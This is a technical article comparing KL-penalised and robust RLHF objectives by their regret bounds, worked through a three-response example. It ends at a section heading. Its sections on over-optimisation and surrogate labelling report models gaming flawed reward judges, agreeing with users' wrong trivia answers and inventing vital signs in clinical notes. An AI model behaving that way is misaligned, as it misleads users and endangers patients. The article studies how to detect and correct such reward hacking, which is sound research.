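# Robust Objectives and the KL Penalty in Training from Human Feedback: Which Bounds Regret Better

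## The two objectives and what regret means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model is then trained further to produce answers that score highly. Companies use RLHF to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

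The score is only an estimate of what people want, and training favours answers that score well, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. The usual safeguard penalises the model in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between it and its version from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Safeguards from robust optimisation instead train the model to do well under the worst of a fixed set of scoring rules, or of data distributions, that remain plausible.

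Researchers usually compare the two objectives by their regret, which is how far the trained model falls short of some other model one could have had instead. They use the word for several different quantities, though, and a model can have zero regret under one definition and a great deal under another.

### From preference pairs to a proxy reward

Theorists treat a language model as a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The pipeline below follows *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). For each prompt, the reference policy generates two responses independently, and a person marks the better one.

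The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects those choices to an underlying true reward $r^*$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each is chosen half the time, and if their rewards differ by 1, the better one is chosen 73% of the time. Nobody observes $r^*$, so the next step is to fit a proxy reward $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood, which selects, from the reward functions the reward model can express, the one that makes the recorded choices most probable.

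The formula depends only on differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that KL-penalised training produces, as Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. The constant also cancels in regret, because regret compares two policies on the same prompts.

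A small example with one prompt and three possible responses makes most of the theory concrete. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.60, B with 0.39 and C with 0.01. The proxy rewards are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The proxy is right about A and B, but the true reward of C is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which.

The doubt falls on C because the reference policy rarely produces it. Among 1,000 pairs sampled from this policy, about 20 contain C, and about 12 of those compare it with A. People prefer C to A 62% of the time if C's true value is 1 and 38% of the time if it is 0, and twelve comparisons are too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

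### The KL-penalised objective and its solution

With the proxy in hand, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. (Much of the theory writes $\eta=1/\beta$ instead, so that a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty.) If the policy can take any shape, the problem has an exact solution, the reference policy times the exponential of the proxy reward over $\beta$, normalised:

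$$\pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

One can get there with a Lagrange multiplier, as *EXACT* (2026) does. A shorter route also yields something useful later. Take logarithms in the formula and rearrange it to $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi_{\hat r}/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Put that into the objective for a single prompt, and it becomes

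$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r}).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi_{\hat r}$, so $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the unique maximiser.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same rearrangement to avoid training a separate reward model. It substitutes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fits the policy to the preference pairs. The $\log Z$ term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards.

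The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by some factor, so a response that the reference policy cannot produce keeps probability zero. But a rare response can quickly become common. In the example, the odds of C against A start at 1 to 60, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. The table gives the result for two values of $\beta$. Regret here is the true reward of the best response minus the policy's expected true reward.

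| Policy | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward if C is worth 0 | Regret if C is worth 0 | Regret if C is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.035 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.288 | 0.001 | 0.711 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

### Over-optimisation

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. If C is worthless, the true reward rises at first, from 0.30 to 0.39, and then drops to less than half of its starting value. This fall in the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising is called over-optimisation.

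The standard measurement of overoptimisation in language models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of runs they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses.

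In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and declined. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted were

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-$n$. The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a real test of prediction, since Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$. More comparison data raised the gold score and reduced the damage. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

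Random error alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, with the reward and the noise both normally distributed, the true reward would rise less than the proxy but would still rise whenever the proxy did. The gold score can fall only if the noise has a different distribution or the errors are concentrated in the outputs the optimiser favours, as with C.

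The result has two limits that matter here. The gold model is itself a reward model, so the curve shows how one model diverges from another and measures human preferences only indirectly. The main reinforcement-learning runs also had no KL penalty, and when Gao and colleagues added one, it acted much like stopping early. The pattern does extend to methods without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO-style training, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

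### The robust objective

A robust objective replaces the single proxy with an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$, the collection of possibilities that one is not prepared to rule out, and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\;J_u(\pi),$$

where $J_u(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward if possibility $u$ holds. It helps to picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the member of the set that hurts it most. In the example, let the set contain the two candidate truths about C. The reference policy then has a worst-case value of 0.30, the $\beta=0.5$ policy 0.39 and the $\beta=0.1$ policy 0.14.

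Papers under the heading "robust RLHF" put different things into $\mathcal U$. The most direct choice is a set of rewards. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, begin with distributions over reward functions, since users differ, and show that only the mean reward affects a policy's value. For each prompt, their set reduces to all reward vectors within a radius $\delta$ of the proxy's. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use a penalty instead of a hard boundary. They start from a probability distribution over each response's reward and let the adversary replace it with any other, with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two.

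The set can also contain distributions of prompts. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, optimise the policy against the worst prompt distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training prompts. Their objective includes the KL penalty, so the two safeguards can be combined. It leaves the proxy reward unchanged, so it protects against changes in what users ask but not against a proxy that misjudges C. With only one prompt, the prompt distribution cannot change, so this form of robustness has no effect.

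The set can instead contain distributions of preference data. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) let the adversary alter the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels, and fit the policy to minimise the worst resulting DPO loss. Mandal and colleagues take the same approach when fitting the reward model.

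Most of these ambiguity sets contain every distribution within a divergence $r$ of the observed one, as defined in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). The choice of divergence matters as much as the radius. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, for robust DPO, that a KL set reweights examples already in the data, while a Wasserstein set can move them to nearby examples that are not in the data. The KL divergence therefore has two unrelated uses. It measures the distance between two policies when used in the penalty, and how far off the data, or a belief about the reward, might be when used in an ambiguity set.

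The Bradley–Terry model leaves additive constants in the reward free, so the worst-case value over a set of candidate rewards can depend on how those constants are chosen. Adding 10 to every response's reward under one candidate doesn't change how well it fits the preference data, but that candidate may stop being the worst case. The set therefore needs a convention that fixes the constants before its worst-case value is well defined.

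### What papers call regret

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy and $\hat\pi$ for the trained policy. The plainest regret is

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the comparator. Huang and colleagues use this definition and allow any comparator. The choice is not innocent. If C is worth 1, the reference policy has a regret of 0.69 against the policy that always gives C, but only 0.19 against the one that always gives A. A theorem that promises low regret against "any policy that the data cover well" may promise nothing about the best policy.

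Worst-case regret takes the largest such gap over an ambiguity set of rewards:

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal U}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

Each candidate reward has its own best policy, so the comparator now changes with the reward. The reference policy has a regret of 0.20 under one candidate and 0.69 under the other, so its worst-case regret is 0.69. The regret-robust objective minimises worst-case regret, and Wang and colleagues propose it in place of maximising the worst-case value. Worst-case regret bounds the true regret only if the true reward is in the candidate set.

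Regularised regret counts the KL penalty as a real cost. It compares policies by $J_\beta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the comparator is the policy $\pi^*_\beta$ that maximises $J_\beta$, i.e. the KL-penalised solution for the true reward. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) adopt this measure in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. By the rearrangement above, with $r^*$ in place of $\hat r$, it has a neat form:

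$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

So it measures how closely training recovers one particular randomised policy, which on purpose keeps giving some worse responses.

In online training, the learner gets fresh feedback and updates its policy in each of $T$ rounds, and the cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps over all rounds. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the regularised version can grow as slowly as $\log T$, where earlier analyses had $\sqrt T$. The proof in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) makes the reason fairly easy to see. The regularised gap in a round is at most $1/\beta$ times the average *squared* error of the fitted reward. Squared error shrinks roughly like $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, and the sum of $1/t$ is about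 $\log T$. A gap in plain reward generally scales with the error itself, which is roughly $1/\sqrt t$ and sums to about $\sqrt T$.

The logarithmic regret therefore depends largely on which quantity is summed, and it requires a penalty that is not too weak. For a problem with $K$ responses and no prompts, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives an upper bound of order $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$, which becomes roughly $\sqrt{KT}$ when the penalty is weak.

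Bounds on these quantities cannot be ranked by size. Kang shows this with two results for the same algorithm and data. The algorithm's cumulative regularised regret grows like $\log T$. When it is scored instead by whether the fitted reward ranks the best response first, its cumulative regret stays below a constant for all $T$, provided that the best response always leads the others by some minimum margin.

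In the example, either regret can be the larger. Suppose C is worth 1, so that the proxy is exactly right. The $\beta=0.5$ policy is then the regularised optimum, so its regularised regret is zero, but its plain regret is 0.58. If C is instead worth 0 and $\beta=0.1$, the plain regret is 0.36 and the regularised regret is 0.59.

Conversion is possible at a price. For any comparator $\pi_c$, the definitions give

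$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\underbrace{J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regularised regret}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The middle term contributes the most to the bound. At $\beta=0.5$, it is $\beta\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.26, if the comparator always gives A, and $\beta\log 100$, or 2.3, if the comparator always gives C. A bound of 2.3 is useless when no reward exceeds 1.

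### Coverage

Whether the data can support a low-regret policy depends on whether they contain the responses that matter. A coverage coefficient puts a number on this. Huang and colleagues use

$$\mathcal C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

the average factor by which $\pi$ raises the probability of its own responses over the policy that produced the data. The reference policy itself scores 1. Always giving A scores $1/0.60$, about 1.7; always giving B, about 2.6; always giving C, 100.

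Regret bounds for learning from a fixed dataset usually scale with $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient and $n$ is the number of samples. An all-policy bound uses the largest coefficient among all the policies the learner might have chosen, while a single-policy bound uses the comparator's own. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives theorems of both kinds, which are almost identical except for this coefficient. In the example, when the comparator is "always A", the coefficient is 100 under an all-policy bound and 1.7 under a single-policy bound. The all-policy bound therefore requires about 60 times as much data for the same guarantee, entirely because of a response that the comparator never gives.

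The difference comes from how the learner handles responses it has little data on. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a choice among options whose average rewards the learner must estimate. A learner that picks the option with the highest estimate may choose a bad one that happened to score well in a few samples, so it needs good data on every option. If it instead picks the option with the highest *lower confidence bound*, the bottom of the plausible range for its reward, it falls short of the option it is compared with by at most the uncertainty about that option. This approach, called pessimism, gives single-policy guarantees. Since the reference policy covers itself perfectly, such a guarantee also implies that training, given enough data, cannot leave the model much worse than it started. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide this guarantee.

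Coverage coefficients, like regrets, have several definitions that are not interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues' *Sharp Analysis* uses one that does not depend on a target policy. It is the largest squared disagreement between two candidate rewards on any response, divided by their average squared disagreement under the reference policy. For the two candidates in the example, this is $1/0.01=100$, even for someone who only cares about A. For preference data, *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a definition based on differences in reward between the target and a baseline policy, because comparisons only provide information about reward differences.

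In practice, probability ratios can be far larger than in a three-response example. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites an average ratio above $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, between a policy during RLHF and its starting point. A bound that contains such a coefficient is almost uninformative about that policy at any realistic $n$. Single-policy bounds avoid this problem only by using a comparator closer to the starting policy.

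## The case for the KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far a flawed proxy can pull the policy, and $\beta$ sets the limit. The table adds $\beta=0.2$ to the two earlier penalties. The last column gives the regularised regret if C is worthless. If C is worth 1, the proxy is exactly right, so the regularised regret is zero in every row.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL from reference | Regret if C is worth 0 | Regret if C is worth 1 | Regularised regret if C is worth 0 |
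|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.035 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.796 | 0.042 | 0.162 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.001 | 0.711 | 2.81 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

Weakening the penalty from $\beta = 0.5$ to $0.2$ lowers regret whether C is good or worthless, because the benefit of taking probability away from B outweighs any harm from giving more to C. Halving $\beta$ to $0.1$ then cuts regret by two-thirds if C is good but more than triples it if C is worthless.

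None of this favours the KL penalty over other ways of constraining a policy. The best argument for it is that learning the policy that maximises the penalised objective takes far fewer labels than learning the one that maximises reward alone.

### Why small reward errors cost only their square

The proxy's error on each response is $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$. The trained policy is the ideal penalised policy reweighted by that error, $\hat\pi\propto\pi^*_\beta\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$. As $s$ runs from 0 to 1, the policies $\pi_s\propto\pi^*_\beta\,e^{s\Delta/\beta}$ form a path from the ideal policy to the trained one.

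Let $\Lambda(s)=\log\mathbb E_{\pi^*_\beta}[e^{s\Delta/\beta}]$. Its first derivative is the mean of $\Delta/\beta$ under $\pi_s$, and its second derivative is the variance. The KL divergence from $\hat\pi$ to $\pi^*_\beta$ equals $\Lambda'(1)-\Lambda(1)$, which integration by parts turns into $\int_0^1 s\,\Lambda''(s)\,ds$. Regularised regret is $\beta$ times that divergence, so for a single prompt

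$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta)\,ds\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\max_{0\le s\le1}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(\Delta).$$

A variance is a squared quantity, so halving every error divides this bound by about four. Errors have this squared effect because the penalised objective curves smoothly and levels off at its maximum, so a small step away from the maximum barely lowers it. Expected reward alone has no curvature. Its maximum is at a corner where one response gets all the probability, and a small error can move the policy to the wrong corner.

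If the proxy gets the difference between two responses' rewards wrong by $e$, a policy trained without a penalty can pick the wrong response and lose up to $e$. With a KL penalty of coefficient $\beta$, the variance of the error is at most $e^2/4$, so the regularised regret is at most $e^2/(8\beta)$. At $\beta=0.5$, this bound is 0.0025 for an error of 0.1 and 0.000025 for an error of 0.01.

"Small" here means small compared with $\beta$. In the running example with $\beta=0.2$ and C worthless, the error on C is 1, five times $\beta$. The ideal policy gives C so rarely that the variance under it yields a regret estimate of 0.003. The actual regret is 0.13, about 40 times larger, because the policies further along the path give C much more often.

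### From squared errors to fast rates

Zhao and colleagues' *Sharp Analysis* uses a slightly looser version of this bound to calculate how many labels suffice. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and some $B$, that the true reward belongs to a known class of $N$ functions, and that training solves the penalised problem exactly. The reference policy must also cover the class, meaning that their coverage coefficient $D^2$, which is 100 in the example, is finite.

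The learner works in two stages. It first collects $m$ ratings on responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the penalised policy for it. Then it collects $n$ more ratings on that interim policy's responses and refits the reward on everything. To bring the regularised regret down to order $\epsilon$, it needs about

$$m\approx\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}\,B^2\log N,\qquad n\approx\frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon}\,B^2\log N.$$

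The first stage reduces the error on every response to $\beta$ or less. After that, no policy on the path makes any response more likely than the interim policy does by more than a constant factor ($e^4$), so the second batch of ratings covers the responses where the remaining errors matter. Earlier analyses needed order $C^2/\epsilon^2$ ratings, where $C$ is the largest probability ratio between any policy and the reference policy. In the new bound, coverage adds a number of ratings that doesn't grow as the target $\epsilon$ shrinks. With comparisons instead of ratings, a factor of $e^B$ replaces $B^2$, which makes little difference for rewards up to 1 but makes the required number of comparisons impractically large for rewards up to 10.

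For $\beta=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the example needs 2,500 ratings in the first stage and 500 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor $1/\epsilon^2$ alone is 10,000.

Online training can do without the coverage condition. In *Logarithmic Regret*, Zhao and colleagues have the learner refit the reward after every round and add a bonus to each response, larger where the data leave more room for error. It then samples from the penalised policy for this inflated reward. With high probability, the cumulative regularised regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

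$$\frac{d}{\beta}\,\log(NT),$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a new response can surprise a learner that has already fitted all the earlier ones.

In the proof, the bonus makes the learner try uncertain responses and ensures that the inflated reward overestimates the true reward everywhere. Because all the errors then have the same sign, the squared error is largest under the policy at the end of the path, which is the policy that generated the response. The learner therefore collects data under the same policy whose errors appear in the bound. Older proofs used similar bonuses but dropped the KL terms early, which left a sum of bonuses instead of a sum of squared bonuses and so gave a $\sqrt T$ regret bound.

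Zhao and colleagues connect their result to how little data language models seem to need. A 52-billion-parameter Claude model and DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. These examples are weak evidence for the theory, because a good pretrained model would need little data with or without a penalty.

### What the fast rates imply for true reward

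All of these bounds are on regularised regret. No comparator $\pi_c$ has a higher penalised value than the ideal policy, so by the earlier conversion, plain regret is at most the regularised regret plus $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At $\beta=0.2$, with C worthless and "always A" as the comparator, this bound is $0.13+0.10=0.23$, while the actual regret is 0.10.

More data shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. To guarantee a plain regret of $\epsilon$, one therefore has to lower $\beta$ as well. Let $\kappa$ be the comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy, and give each term half of the budget. Then $\beta$ can be at most $\epsilon/2\kappa$, and the two stages of labelling become

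$$m\approx\frac{4\kappa^2D^2}{\epsilon^2},\qquad n\approx\frac{4\kappa}{\epsilon^2},$$

again up to constants and logarithms. The fast rate is gone. So is the other advantage, because coverage once more multiplies $1/\epsilon^2$. Against "always A" with $\epsilon=0.01$, the penalty has to fall to about 0.01, and the counts rise to about a million for the first stage and 20,000 for the second.

A better algorithm would not improve the rate. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\min(1/\beta\epsilon,\,1/\epsilon^2)\log N$ for every algorithm, so the penalty stops helping once $\beta$ is as small as $\epsilon$.

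The same thing happens online. Adding $\beta\kappa$ per round to the logarithmic bound and choosing the best $\beta$ for a given $T$ gives a total of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ when $d$, $N$ and $\kappa$ are fixed. For $K$ responses and no prompts, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* puts the change from logarithmic to square-root growth at $\beta=\sqrt{K/T}$ and proves nearly matching lower bounds on both sides of that threshold.

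Holding $\beta$ fixed avoids the slow rate only for regularised regret. Suppose C is worthless and the learner finds this out. The ideal penalised policy at $\beta=0.2$ then gives A 94.8% of the time and loses 0.026 against "always A" in every round. Over 10,000 rounds that adds up to about 260 units of plain regret, none of which counts as regularised regret.

A defender of the penalty can answer that regularised regret is the right measure. Zhao and colleagues motivate the KL term partly by the "alignment tax", a model's loss of earlier abilities during RLHF. If moving away from the reference policy does harm that the reward doesn't capture, the penalty belongs in the objective and the fast rates apply as stated. But then $\beta$ has to reflect the size of that harm. People who tune $\beta$ to get the highest score from human judges are treating true reward as the goal, so the conversion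 applies to them.

### Greedy methods and bounded regret

The KL penalty also makes exploration easier, whichever regret one cares about. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves logarithmic regularised regret for a learner that uses neither an exploration bonus nor pessimism. In each round, the learner draws one response from the current penalised policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a preference between them, and refits. With a fixed dataset, the greedy policy reaches regularised regret $\epsilon$ with about $1/\epsilon$ comparisons, and the data need to cover only a single policy.

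Greedy sampling works here because the penalty keeps the policy from settling on one response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised policy's probability for any response stays within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's, so every response the reference policy can produce continues to appear in the data. But the regret bound then contains a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta=0.5$, 148 at $\beta=0.2$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

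In the running example, this helps when the proxy overrates C, because the policy then produces C and the new labels reveal the mistake. Pairs from the reference policy alone gave about 12 comparisons of C with A per 1,000, and the majority of 12 is wrong about C about one time in five. If one response in each pair comes from the $\beta=0.2$ policy, 1,000 pairs contain about 105 such comparisons, and the majority is wrong about one time in 200. The error lasts much longer when the proxy underrates C. If the proxy had C at 0 when its true value was 1, the new policy would almost never produce it, and only about 10 comparisons per 1,000 would pair it with A.

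Kang's constant bound on cumulative regret, mentioned earlier, also applies to greedy online RLHF. It covers only "temperature-zero" regret, the true reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks first. People never see that policy during training, because the learner samples from the penalised policy. So the bound describes what would happen if one used the penalty to collect data and then dropped it at deployment.

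The proof assumes that the best response leads by a minimum margin. A fitted reward that ranks the wrong response first therefore fits the preferences measurably worse than the true reward does. The probability that such a reward is still the best fit after $t$ comparisons falls exponentially in $t$, so the sum of these probabilities over $t$ is finite.

The margin condition is strong because it must hold for every reward in the fitted class, not just the true one. In the example, it holds if the only candidates are C = 0 and C = 1, since the best response leads by 0.5 either way. It fails if C can have any value in between, because C ties with A at 0.5. The same problem arises for any reward model with continuously adjustable weights. If two settings of the weights favour different responses, some setting between them leaves those responses nearly tied. The condition can therefore hold only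 if every setting favours the same response, in which case there is nothing to learn. The theorem is informative for lists of well-separated candidate rewards, but not for reward models, because their weights vary continuously.

Kang's simulation has the same difficulty, as the paper acknowledges, because it fits a class that includes a reward of zero for everything. In 50 runs with six possible responses, the one-step regret still fell to nearly zero within 100 rounds, so the conclusion may well hold even when the condition fails. But the true reward was chosen to have a margin. The script went through 46 random problems before it found one where the best response always led by at least 0.2.

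The constant also depends heavily on $\beta$. With pairwise comparisons, the online bound contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. In the running example, $B$ is 0.69, so the factor is about 60,000 at $\beta=0.5$ and about a trillion at $\beta=0.2$.

### Choosing which responses to label

Sampling from the penalised policy can expose the proxy's mistakes by accident, but one can also look for them deliberately. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) start with a cheap judge, usually another language model, and a small budget for expert labels. They use the labels to correct the judge and then train against the corrected judge. This requires choosing which responses the experts should see.

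Their first theorem follows from the variance bound above. If the labelled responses come from a distribution $\rho$ and the corrected reward is $r$, then

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\max_{s,\,y}\frac{\pi_s(y)}{\rho(y)}\right)\mathrm{Var}_\rho(r^*-r).$$

(Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) The variance is the remaining error on the kind of response the experts labelled. The factor before it measures how much more often the trained model could produce some response than the experts saw it.

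Envelope sampling chooses $\rho$ to make the coverage factor as small as possible. For each response, it takes the highest probability that training could give that response under any plausible reward, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. In the example at $\beta=0.2$, A reaches at most 0.948 (if C is worthless), B at most 0.051 and C at most 0.162 (if C is worth 1). These maximums add up to 1.16, which is the coverage factor, and after rescaling, experts see C in 14% of cases. Labelling responses from the reference policy instead gives a coverage factor of 16.

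For language models, Dandapanthula and colleagues define the plausible rewards as those within a set distance of the judge. The envelope then depends only on the probabilities of the model trained against the uncorrected judge. One can draw from it by sampling that model and rejecting some of its more common responses. In a simplified case, there are $K$ rare bad responses that together have probability $\epsilon$. Finding them all by labelling draws from the reference policy takes about $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ draws. Labelling draws from the envelope takes about $K\log K$, and no other choice of distribution can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

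They ran two experiments. In the first, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% after optimisation against the uncorrected judge. In the second, a model wrote clinical notes for a judge that rewarded completeness, and learned to invent vital signs. The labels in the second experiment covered only eight notes, and GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician.

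| Source of the labelled responses | Wrong trivia answers, 256 labels | Quality of clinical notes | Notes with severe fabrications, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.5% | 0.589 | 29 |
| Model trained against the judge | 4.8% | 0.680 | 1 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 0.666 | 4 |

Most of the gain comes from labelling what the optimised model produces. The envelope's extra weighting helps with the trivia questions but makes no clear difference to the quality of the notes. It is useful that most of the gain doesn't depend on the weighting, because nobody can check its assumption that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge. The clinical result comes from three random seeds and an AI referee, so it supports the general direction of the effect more than the exact numbers.

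Greedy sampling and envelope sampling both suggest that fresh labels can replace pessimism. A pessimistic learner rates C low because it has little data on it, even if C is good. With a labelling budget, the learner can find out how good C is. This requires someone to label responses after optimisation has begun, and bad responses must be recognisable and harmless to produce in the meantime. With a fixed dataset, neither method is available, so caution has to come from the objective, for instance through the chi-squared penalty.

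### The penalty in current training recipes

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues described the KL-penalised objective as standard in nearly all RLHF practice. As of November 2026, practice is more mixed. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find little consensus in how the leading open models are trained, even on which objective to optimise. DeepSeek's training procedures and ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, keep an explicit KL penalty but periodically reset the reference policy to the latest version of the model. Kimi K1.5 and K2 have no separate penalty term. Their training fits the log ratio between the new policy and the latest version to the rewards, which implicitly limits how far the policy moves from that version. A few methods, such as A\*-PO and SPO, keep the original reference policy in that ratio.

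ProRL introduced resets because a penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the training loss and slow the updates. Huang and colleagues add a theoretical reason. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, a fixed-reference penalty has to be as weak as order $\epsilon$, in line with the conversion above, and a penalty that weak no longer stabilises the optimisation. In their one-prompt example, the starting model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. Plain gradient ascent first drives that probability down to about $e^{-c/\sqrt\epsilon}$ for some constant $c$, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, and with a KL penalty of any strength. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and the policy still eventually reaches the best response.

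Resets change what the penalty protects against, though. If training solves each round exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the solution for a single round with penalty $\beta/t$. In the running example, one round at $\beta=0.2$ gives C 16% of the time. A second round with the same proxy produces exactly the $\beta=0.1$ policy, with C at 71%, and a third takes it to 97%. The penalty limits the size of each step and no longer limits the total distance. Huang and colleagues assume that training sees the true reward, which is reasonable for mathematics problems with checkable answers. With a learned proxy, someone would have to label the new policy's responses between rounds, or each reset would compound the same mistake.

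## The case that the KL penalty is too weak

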